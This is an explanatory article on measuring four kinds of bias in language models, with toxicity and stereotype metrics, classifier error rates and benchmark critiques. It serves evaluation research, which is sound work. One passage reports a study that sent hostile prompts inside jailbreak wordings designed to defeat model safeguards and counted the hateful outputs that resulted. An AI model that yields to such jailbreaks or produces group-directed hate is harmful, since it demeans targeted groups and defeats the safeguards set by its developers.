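# Toxicity, stereotyping, counterfactual unfairness and allocational harm: four kinds of bias in language model evaluation

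## What are the four categories, and where do they come from?

Bias evaluation tests whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, treats or portrays social groups unfairly. "Bias" covers several different faults, which evaluators often sort into four categories. Toxicity is language that attacks, threatens or incites hatred, here especially against a social group. Stereotyping links a group to a fixed trait or role, and it can occur in polite, neutral-sounding text. Counterfactual unfairness occurs when changing only a person's group in the input changes the model's output, although the group should make no difference. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution between groups of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or medical care.

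A company that uses a language model to summarise job applications and propose a shortlist could encounter all four kinds of bias. A summary that calls an immigrant applicant "another freeloader who should go home" is toxic. A courteous summary can still contain a stereotype, such as the claim that an applicant for an accounts job would bring warmth to the reception desk because she is a mother of two. If the same CV is submitted under the names Daniel and Danielle, and the model writes that Daniel "led a team of six" but Danielle "worked in a team of six", the difference is counterfactual unfairness. Allocational harm occurs if, over a month, the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women with comparable qualifications, which could happen even if every summary were unobjectionable.

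In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define a protected attribute as the identity trait that members of a social group share. Their examples of groups come largely from United States anti-discrimination law, which covers traits such as age, disability, national origin, race, religion and sex. They add that many of these groups are socially constructed and that people dispute their boundaries, but that nobody can measure a disparity without first deciding who belongs to each group.

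*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024), a framework for choosing bias tests, defines a use case as one model together with the population of prompts it will receive in a particular application. A prompt population is a collection of inputs from which an evaluator can draw a representative sample, such as a hospital's clinical notes, each with an instruction to summarise it. The same model in a hiring office and in a hospital therefore counts as two use cases, and the evaluator has to test each separately.

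A classifier here is a separate model that reads a text and returns a score, for example from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). The evaluator picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and counts the texts that score at or above it. If the classifier puts a text on the wrong side of the cut-off, that text is miscounted.

### Allocation and representation

The four categories grew out of an older distinction between allocative and representational harms. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper called *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning* at SIGCIS, a meeting of historians of computing, in Philadelphia. That December Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to people who build machine learning systems in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias" at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in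 Long Beach, California, which drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

Most of that audience knew "bias" as a statistical term for a systematic error in an estimate. Crawford pointed out that a system without bias in that sense can still produce a result that a court would call biased. Crawford then distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as Gizmodo quoted the talk. Crawford's hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system strengthens "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. Crawford's example was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

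Allocational harm happens at a definite moment and can be counted, whereas representational harm affects attitudes and beliefs slowly, which makes it harder to formalise or trace. Packt, a technology publisher, recorded this contrast in its notes on Crawford's talk, along with five kinds of representational harm from the slides: stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation, and "ex-nomination", which means leaving the dominant group unnamed so that it is taken as the norm.

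Crawford connected the two harms through work by Latanya Sweeney, who reported in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that an employer who looked up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant, turning a harm of representation into a harm of allocation. This is plausible, but the argument includes no measurement of what employers actually did. Crawford did not want the case to rest on hiring, and argued in the keynote that associating Black people with crime does harm outside any hiring decision because it shapes how a whole society understands them.

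Allocative harm nonetheless got most of the early attention in machine learning. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, attribute this to people being able to measure it and more readily recognising it as harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, similarly recommends the software mainly for harms of allocation and of quality of service (a system working worse for some users than for others), on the grounds that these are the easiest to measure.

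### What researchers meant by "bias"

Research on language showed the reverse pattern. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. The team, which included Barocas and Wallach from the 2017 paper, sorted each paper twice, first by the harm cited as its motivation and then by the harm its technique could measure or reduce. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four offered a technique for it. For stereotyping the figures were 50 and 58, so some papers with techniques for stereotyping cited a different harm as their motivation.

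One likely reason is that more than a third of the papers dealt with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents words. Embeddings don't make hiring decisions themselves. Critics could show that an embedding placed women's names nearer to domestic words, and then suppose that a hiring tool built on it would reject women. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers went from a stereotype to a later allocational harm, usually in résumé filtering, and often didn't measure that harm. In the hiring example, such a paper finds the remark about the reception desk and assumes the gap in the shortlist, which may well exist but has to be measured.

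The survey's more general complaint was that papers often did not tell the reader which behaviour was harmful, in what way, to whom, or why. About a third had no apparent ethical concern behind them at all, and worried instead about things such as accuracy. The phrase "racial bias" shows what this vagueness can hide. Blodgett and colleagues collected three findings that had all gone by that name:

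- Embeddings placed African-American names closer to unpleasant words than European-American names.
- Sentiment software gave different scores to sentences depending on which of the two kinds of name they contained.
- Toxicity detectors rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets.

In the first two cases, the people at risk are those a text mentions. In the third, they are the people who wrote it, and the likely harm is that a platform deletes their posts. A single remedy for "racial bias" would have to fix all three problems, and there is no reason to expect that one exists. The survey recommended specifying the harm and who suffers it every time, and treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, without relying on a hypothetical job application to make them seem urgent.

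The advice became famous but was not widely followed. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, read 189 papers from a decade of work at leading conferences and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those, 61 offered examples instead, and the other 94 evaluated or defined bias purely through a mathematical measure. The decade began before the 2020 survey, so the total alone doesn't show how much practice changed afterwards. But Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that explicitly cited the survey's demand when defining bias.

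In a smaller review, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) read 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias and similarly concluded that this literature still fails to define bias accurately or explain why biased systems are harmful. One of the papers, for instance, measured how far models favour Western culture in English and Arabic, but gave examples of cultural bias instead of defining it and didn't explain why the favouritism hurts anyone. The conclusion is one reader's judgement of a hand-picked sample.

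### From nine harms to four categories

Gallegos and colleagues took up the complaint by writing a catalogue. They define social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, and they divide it into nine types of harm. Seven are representational:

- derogatory language, such as slurs and insults that denigrate a group;
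- toxicity, which they define as offensive language that attacks a group, threatens it, or incites hate or violence against it;
- stereotyping, by which they mean negative and generally immutable abstractions about a labelled group;
- misrepresentation, where an unrepresentative picture stands for everyone in the group (a chatbot that offers its sympathy to a user who mentions being an autistic father);
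- erasure, the omission of a group's language or experiences;
- exclusionary norms, which treat the dominant group as the default, as the phrase "both genders" does;
- disparate system performance, where the software handles one group's language less well than another's.

The remaining two categories are allocational. Direct discrimination explicitly treats people differently because of their group. Indirect discrimination looks neutral but works through proxies, as when a lender's software relies on postcodes that correlate with race.

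Counterfactual unfairness is not among the nine. The closest idea in the survey is invariance, which appears in a separate list of five "fairness desiderata", or conditions that someone might want a model to satisfy. To test invariance, an evaluator replaces the social group mentioned in an input with another group and checks whether the two outputs are the same by some chosen measure. Another condition on the list is fairness through unawareness, which in evaluation usually means that the prompts do not explicitly mention a protected attribute. Gallegos and colleagues do not endorse any of the five for every purpose, because the right one depends on the application and on whose interests are at stake.

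The grouping into four comes from Bouchard's framework, which credits it to Gallegos and colleagues, though it only loosely matches their categories. Bouchard takes toxicity and stereotyping from the seven representational types, merges the two kinds of discrimination into "allocational harms", and moves invariance from the list of conditions to the list of risks, renaming it counterfactual unfairness. The four make a sensible set of tests, since an evaluator can run each one on a model's outputs without looking inside the model. They are uneven as a classification of harms, because two are kinds of representational harm, one covers all allocational harm, and one is a fairness criterion that a model either meets or fails.

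The unevenness matters in practice because the four categories cover different things. Toxicity and stereotyping concern what a text expresses about a group. Allocational harm concerns who receives which resources or opportunities. Counterfactual unfairness concerns whether the group made a difference to the output, and a difference doesn't necessarily mean that anybody was worse off. In a live hiring tool, only Danielle's summary would exist, because Daniel is a name the auditor made up. If the recruiter would have interviewed her on either summary, she has lost no opportunity, although the model still described her less favourably than it should have. Some differences are appropriate, since good medical advice may depend on a patient's sex. A tool could also pass a test of invariance while writing the same insult about immigrants into every summary, whatever the applicant's name.

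In the two textual categories, a biased sentence is distinct from the harm it does. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, take this distinction from the philosophy of language. When somebody asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request, and its effect is that someone passes the salt. Similarly, they argue, stereotyping and demeaning are acts that a system's output performs, and the harm is their effect, which is to further entrench a social hierarchy and possibly to change what readers believe or how they feel. They hold that some entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the text. Effects on belief and feeling may come later, and a classifier that scores sentences does not measure them.

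Corvi and colleagues also define stereotyping more broadly than Gallegos and colleagues, for whom a stereotype is negative. In the broader definition, a stereotype can be negative, neutral or flattering, provided that it presents the members of a group as alike, sets them apart from others, and treats the trait as a mark of really belonging to the group. The description of the mother who would bring warmth to the reception desk, if taken at face value as a compliment, is a stereotype only under this broader definition. The broader definition is better suited to evaluating hiring tools, since a compliment can steer a person away from a job as surely as an insult.

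| Category | Place in the nine-harm taxonomy | Unit examined | Data needed | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A type of representational harm | One text | Outputs from the use case's own prompts; a classifier or human raters | The group under attack, and any member of it who reads the text |
| Stereotyping | A type of representational harm | Many texts (sometimes one is enough) | A large sample of outputs; lists of group words and trait words, or a stereotype classifier | Members of the group at large, including people who never use the system |
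| Counterfactual unfairness | None: a fairness criterion | A pair of outputs | Prompts that differ only in the group, and the output for each | Possibly nobody; otherwise the person whose group gets the worse version |
| Allocational harm | Both allocational types, direct and indirect discrimination | A set of decisions | The decisions and each person's group; for some tests, also who was in fact qualified | People who lose a job, a loan or care |

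The entry for stereotyping is "many texts" because some stereotypes are visible only when outputs are counted together. For example, a model might call women "supportive" in four out of ten summaries and men in one out of ten, without any single summary being at fault. Other stereotypes appear in a single sentence, such as one that declares women unfit for management.

These categories overlap in practice, and Gallegos and colleagues say that their types of harm are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found that many measures could serve for several kinds of harm, so the reviewers classified each one under the harm that its original paper had named. Despite this overlap, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still separates representational from allocational harms, with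 quality of service as a third kind.

A single output can involve all four categories. Suppose the hiring tool writes of one applicant: "A hysterical nag like all women, no use as a manager, do not shortlist." An evaluator can see the insult and the stereotype from this sentence alone. To learn whether the applicant's sex changed the summary, the evaluator has to submit the same application under a man's name more than once, because the model's wording may vary between runs. To learn whether women are losing places at a higher rate than men, the evaluator needs the whole month's decisions and each applicant's sex.

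## How is toxicity measured?

To measure how often a model produces toxic text, an evaluator draws a sample of prompts from the use case. For the hiring tool, these would be real applications. The model responds to every prompt several times, because it may answer the same prompt harmlessly once and with an insult the next time. A classifier scores the responses, and the evaluator counts as toxic those that reach the threshold.

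The simplest summary is the toxic fraction, the share of all responses that count as toxic. With N prompts, m responses to each, and T(i, j) for the score of the j-th response to the i-th prompt,

toxic fraction = (number of responses with T(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / (N × m).

Two other measures depend on the most toxic response to each prompt. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic response. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the responses to a prompt, averaged over all prompts, and it doesn't require a threshold for counting a response as toxic.

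Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts 25 times each, and ten of the 5,000 responses are toxic, each on a different prompt. The toxic fraction is 10/5,000, or 0.002, but the toxicity probability is 10/200, or 0.05. If all ten had come from one prompt, the toxic fraction would be the same, but the toxicity probability would drop to 0.005. The expected maximum toxicity depends on the scores, and would be 0.14 if the worst response scored 0.9 on each of the ten prompts and 0.1 on each of the other 190.

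The toxicity probability also rises with the number of responses generated per prompt. If every response had the same 0.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response would be 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 5%, with 25 responses and about 18% with 100. A toxicity probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how many responses each prompt received.

### From RealToxicityPrompts to newer models

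Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the two worst-response measures along with *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that became the standard test. They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and scored them with the Perspective API, a free Google service for rating comments. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut each sentence in half and had a model continue the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time.

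GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the nontoxic ones. The other four models had similar rates. Some of the nontoxic prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or words like "full of".

Those models had only learned to continue text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) found in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* that training a model to follow instructions makes its output much less toxic. On nontoxic prompts, their toxicity probability for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 20% for the base model and under 3% for the instruction-trained version. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 99% to 63%. They describe this measure as an average score, but on toxic prompts it is higher than their expected maximum toxicity, which is impossible for an average. The figures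 are therefore more reliable for comparing the two versions than as toxicity rates.

Bouchard used the toxic fraction to compare five models from 2024 and 2025 on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 responses from each model for each set. Two sets came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, one with 1,000 prompts labelled as likely to draw out toxic text and the other with 1,000 prompts that had toxicity scores below 0.2. For the other three sets, the models had to summarise everyday conversations, agree or disagree with stereotyped opinions, and complete openings such as "The woman should work as".

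| Model | Challenging prompts | Nontoxic prompts | Conversation summaries | Stereotyped opinions | Open-ended openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.181 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.293 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.351 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.645 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.335 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

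GPT-4o was 60 times as likely to produce toxic text on the challenging prompts as on the nontoxic ones, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was 129 times as likely. Flash-Lite had by far the highest toxicity rate on challenging prompts, but on nontoxic prompts Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate was more than three times Flash-Lite's. The rates of zero are rounded, so each could represent up to a dozen toxic responses.

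Even within one set, a few prompts produce most of the toxic output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 of the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings 100 times each on two models, and most of the openings never led to toxic output. The overall rate for one of the models, OLMo, was 0.6%. The prompt that most often led the other, a LLaMA model, to produce toxic output did so in 27 runs out of 100, compared with 3 for OLMo. An evaluator therefore gains more from adding prompts than from adding runs. If 1% of a tool's prompts are dangerous, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them, however often the evaluator repeats each one.

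Some newer models also refuse direct requests for abuse. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six prompts about each of 34 identity groups, half of them hostile and half neutral or positive. They sent each prompt both plainly and inside two "jailbreaks", wordings designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, produced no hate speech in 1,836 responses each. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful responses. GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 times, and 1,530 of its prompts were hostile, jailbroken or both, so it probably refused nearly all of those and answered the rest. These results are good evidence of how models respond to requests for hate speech, but they don't give a rate for ordinary use, where very few people make such requests.

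### False alarms

The toxic fraction counts every response the classifier flags, including clean ones flagged by mistake, and when toxicity is rare these mistakes can outnumber the true cases. Suppose 200 of 100,000 responses (0.2%) are toxic, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of the clean responses. It then flags 998 clean responses, about five for each toxic one, and the reported toxic fraction is 1.2%, six times the true rate. If 30,000 of the responses were toxic, as could happen with challenging prompts, the same classifier would wrongly flag 700 clean responses, and the reported fraction would be 30.7%, close to the true 30%.

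The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text, so a rate published for one kind is no guide to another. Bouchard's toxicity scores came from the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Becker and colleagues tried the same version on about 7,800 model-written texts about identity groups. Human readers had labelled a little under half of these texts hateful. Detoxify caught 92% of the hateful texts, but 27% of the texts it flagged were not hateful, which works out to a false alarm on roughly 30% of the harmless ones. On Bouchard's conversation summaries, Detoxify flagged at most 0.2% of all responses, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than that. The two studies used different thresholds, but a gap this large must be mostly due to the texts.

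People can correct for this by reading a random sample of the flagged responses. In the example with 1,198 flagged responses, readers would confirm about one in six, which brings the estimate back to 0.2%. They should also read some unflagged responses to see what the classifier missed. Readers disagree with each other too. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured agreement between their raters at 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

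### Identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag text that mentions certain groups. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API, found in early tests that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier trained on comments can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse.

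Becker and colleagues found that Perspective still wrongly flagged 508 texts about gay people as hateful, many of them friendly, and correctly flagged 87. The original study's results did not show these false alarms, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own choice of thresholds explains the difference. So whether a classifier looks fair to a group may depend on a threshold that many papers don't report.

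Dialect also affects toxicity scores. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. This is partly due to the people who label the training data. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

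In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used an older classifier, toxic-bert, to score 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so some of that gap could reflect real differences in content. Welbl and colleagues had a better check because they also used human raters. They gave a model the openings of tweets in each dialect and scored its output with Perspective. The toxicity probability was 0.72 after African American English openings and 0.59 after white-aligned English ones. Human raters found about equal toxicity for the two dialects, though they rated only 100 samples for each.

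Language models now often classify toxicity, and they do fairly well on plain mentions of a group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named. Most of the gaps between groups in false alarms disappeared. When the sentences weren't matched, one model had wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of its 13 mistakes were on slurs that members of the group had reclaimed. With identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. The templates don't vary by dialect, so they don't show whether the dialect problem has gone.

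In the same test, two of the models also made the opposite error, missing hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They tended to describe "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but call the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. An evaluator who relies on such a classifier will undercount attacks on women.

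*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes a method meant to reduce false alarms for particular groups without retraining. The system learns explicit exceptions for harmless text, each with limits on when it applies. Anyone adopting this method would need to check that the exceptions don't also let real attacks through.

### What filtering removes

Developers have also used toxicity classifiers to clean training data and steer a model's output, so the classifiers' errors affect what the model can write. Welbl and colleagues removed every training document that scored above 0.05 for toxicity, which left 22% of the documents. The model trained on the remainder was worse at predicting text in general. Its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

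Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern for GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Human judges also found that the detoxified models' output went off topic more often after prompts in African American English.

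After strong filtering, most of the outputs that Welbl and colleagues' classifier still rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would mainly have meant producing less text about gay people. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, and developers now have other methods, but the risk remains wherever a developer trains against a classifier. A low toxic fraction is therefore more reassuring if the evaluator has also checked that the model handles ordinary requests about minorities.

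### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the Perspective API and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Nobody will be able to rerun those evaluations after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so a fixed set of scores will remain available for reference.

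The old results were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the system without numbering its versions. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks. A model could therefore appear less toxic than an older one only because researchers scored it with a later version.

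Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, so that 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic. This matters a great deal when toxicity is rare. On such data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 0.2% of a model's responses are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.002/0.998, so a response scoring 0.9 has about a 2% chance of being toxic. This assumes that the responses otherwise resemble Jigsaw's data, which they may not.

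None of the replacements is clearly better. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service may change without a change of name, as Perspective did. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, uses a language model as the judge. Becker and colleagues also used one, GPT-5-mini, and compared its labels with human labels. The two disagreed on 14% of the texts, with GPT-5-mini labelling harmless text as hateful 748 times and hateful text as harmless 270 times. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

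### Rudeness, group attacks and quotation

Perspective defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxicity as a category of bias is narrower because it concerns attacks on social groups. A chatbot that swears about a broken printer may be classed as toxic even though it attacks no one. Zhang and colleagues found that their models' most toxic outputs scored high for profanity and insults but lower for identity attacks, so a general toxicity score probably overstates hostility to groups.

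Perspective and toxic-bert both return a separate score for identity attacks, and an evaluator interested in bias should report that score too. Language models used as classifiers can also confuse general abuse with hate speech. All four of Wang and Song's models made the same mistake on 26 texts, and 24 of these were abuse aimed at individuals or at unprotected targets. For example, the models labeled "You are human garbage" as hate speech, though it attacks no protected group.

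Toxicity measures need to treat quotation separately. If an employee complains that a colleague used a slur, an accurate summary of the complaint may have to repeat the slur. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted, but the model still counted them as hateful.

A classifier that receives only the response can't take the user's request into account. Human reviewers can read both the request and the response, and record whether the abuse is in the model's own voice, repeated from the input, or quoted to condemn it. Welbl and colleagues did something similar by showing raters the prompt and asking whether the continuation added to its toxicity.

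### Where toxicity matters most

The risk is greatest where a model writes freely for the public, as in chatbots, companion apps and text completion, because some users will type abuse or try to provoke toxic responses. According to *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early large language model, even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for an application. A much lower rate can still affect many people. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that gives a million responses a day produces 2,000 toxic ones.

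The developer of a public chatbot can't draw a representative sample of prompts before anyone has used it, so Bouchard recommends scoring live responses for toxicity and blocking the worst or sending them to a person. A tool that summarises business documents has more predictable inputs, so testing it on a good sample of them may be enough. The toxicity test applies to any tool that writes text, whether or not the prompts mention a group. If the hiring tool returned only "shortlist" or "reject", there would be no text to score, and the evaluator would have to examine the decisions instead.

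## How is stereotyping measured?

A toxicity classifier scores hostility, so it usually misses a stereotype in polite language, such as the hiring tool's remark about warmth at the reception desk. Bouchard ran a toxicity classifier and a stereotype classifier on the same responses. In the conversation summaries, the toxicity classifier flagged at most 0.2% of any model's responses, while the stereotype classifier flagged 5.6% to 8.9%. In the replies to stereotyped opinions, the toxicity classifier flagged at most 1.3% and the stereotype classifier 10.7% to 28.4%. Some of the responses flagged by the stereotype classifier were probably harmless, but a toxicity filter would have missed nearly all of the real stereotypes.

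Reading responses one at a time can also miss a stereotype that only appears across many of them. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, found that when writing stories, all 23 language models they tested gave jobs in the arts to non-binary characters at least twice as often as to characters in general.

An evaluator therefore has to collect enough outputs to rule out chance. Suppose a model calls four of ten women "supportive" but only one of ten men. If sex made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would turn up about one time in seven. If the model instead calls 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men "supportive", chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 10,000.

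### Counting words near group terms

The simplest way to find such patterns is to count words. The evaluator needs a list of terms for each group ("she" and "mother" for women, "he" and "father" for men) and a list of words that might carry a stereotype, such as job titles. Bouchard's framework includes two measures of this kind, both from earlier research.

For the measure called stereotypical associations, the evaluator takes one listed word, finds every output that contains it, and counts the terms for each group in those outputs. The next step is to compare the groups' shares with a reference distribution, normally an even split. Suppose "receptionist" appears 8 times with female terms and 2 times with male terms. The distance from an even split is half the sum of the differences:

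½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3.

The score is the average of this distance over all the listed words. With two groups and an even reference, it can't exceed 0.5.

Small counts inflate the score. A word that appears once, with one female term, has the maximum distance of 0.5. If a coin toss decided the group for each of ten mentions, the distance would still average about 0.12. The models Bouchard tested scored between 0.22 and 0.41, and without a chance baseline it is hard to tell how much of that comes from rare words.

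The co-occurrence bias score compares two groups at a time and gives more weight to words close to a group term. With the usual setting, each intervening word lowers the weight by 5%, so a word with ten others in between counts for about 0.6. For a listed word w and a group with terms A,

P(w|A) = (w's share of all the weighted words around A) / (frequency of A),

and the score is the average over all listed words of log [P(w|A′) / P(w|A″)], where A′ and A″ are the terms for the two groups. If "receptionist" makes up 2% of the weighted words around female terms and 1% around male terms, and the two sets of terms are equally common, it contributes log 2, or 0.69. A score of 0 is supposed to mean that the words lean towards neither group.

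If "receptionist" leans towards women exactly as strongly as "engineer" leans towards men, the two cancel out and neither stereotype shows up in the overall score. The score also depends on how often the model mentions each group, because the shares already adjust for that frequency and the formula then divides by it again. A model that mentions men twice as often as women would score log 2 in the direction of women, even if it surrounded both with identical words. Evaluators can guard against both problems by publishing the result for each word, along with the group frequencies.

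Neither measure accounts for meaning. The sentence "She is a surgeon, not a receptionist" adds to the count that links women with reception work. Both measures also miss stereotypes expressed in words that aren't on the list.

### Stereotype classifiers

A classifier can recognise a stereotype even when its wording is not on any list. Bouchard's stereotype fraction, the counterpart of the toxic fraction, is the share of responses that a stereotype classifier scores at 0.5 or higher. Because the classifier scores each response separately, it would not flag any of the stories about non-binary artists.

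Bouchard computed all three measures for gender on the five models and five sets of prompts described in the section on toxicity. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models.

| Prompts | Stereotype fraction | Co-occurrence bias score | Stereotypical associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 0.082–0.162 | 0.593–0.785 | 0.317–0.371 |
| Nontoxic | 0.028–0.050 | 0.570–0.827 | 0.305–0.406 |
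| Conversation summaries | 0.056–0.089 | 0.413–0.559 | 0.290–0.309 |
| Stereotyped opinions | 0.107–0.284 | 0.372–0.501 | 0.217–0.301 |
| Open-ended openings | 0.025–0.077 | 0.389–0.620 | 0.231–0.302 |

Bouchard describes the two word-count measures as relatively stable across prompts and concludes that they are less sensitive to prompt content. They varied by a factor of up to 2.2 for one model, while the stereotype fraction varied by a factor of between four and nine for every model.

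It is more troubling that the word counts and the classifier disagree about the stereotyped opinions. All five models got their lowest scores on both word counts with these prompts, but four of the five got their highest stereotype fraction from the classifier. An evaluator would therefore call these the safest of the five sets of prompts based on word counts, but would usually call them the most dangerous based on the classifier.

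The form of the prompts may explain this. Each one states an opinion about a group and asks whether the model agrees. A reply that rejects the opinion will probably mention both men and women, which evens out the word counts. It will also repeat the stereotype to reject it, which could trigger the classifier. Bouchard read the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and borderline replies and noticed no systematic errors, but did not measure the classifier's error rate. The classifier flagged 28.4% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies, but nobody knows how many of those endorse a stereotype.

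A measure that reacts strongly to the prompts isn't necessarily more valid, since a classifier that only detected the topic of gender roles would react to them too. Researchers can test validity by having people label whether each response in a sample endorses, rejects or only mentions a stereotype, then checking which measure agrees with those labels.

### Sentence benchmarks

Many studies measure stereotyping with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used for every model. StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy published in 2021, includes sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. An item in this style might be "The grandmother was ___ with her new computer", with the options "hopeless", "brilliant" and "purple". The stereotype score is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference.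 The meaningless option is used to check whether the model prefers words that make sense in the sentence. CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, consists of pairs of sentences that are nearly identical except for the group they mention. Its score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more probable.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four such datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that it was often unclear what they measured and that they relied on unstated assumptions. Le Jeune and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that many widely used datasets have no precise working definition of what they are meant to measure and contain ambiguous or unrealistic items.

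Suppose a benchmark pairs the "stereotyped" sentence "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" with the contrasting sentence "Mongolians eat a lot of salmon". A model that prefers the first may only have learned where people catch salmon. It isn't obvious that the sentence harms Norwegians, or that a fair model should assign the two sentences equal probability. If a benchmark includes many pairs like this, its overall percentage reflects knowledge of geography as well as harmful stereotypes, so a lower score isn't clearly an improvement. A model could also reach the 50% target while strongly favoring stereotypes on half the topics, if it reversed them on the other half.

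### Question answering

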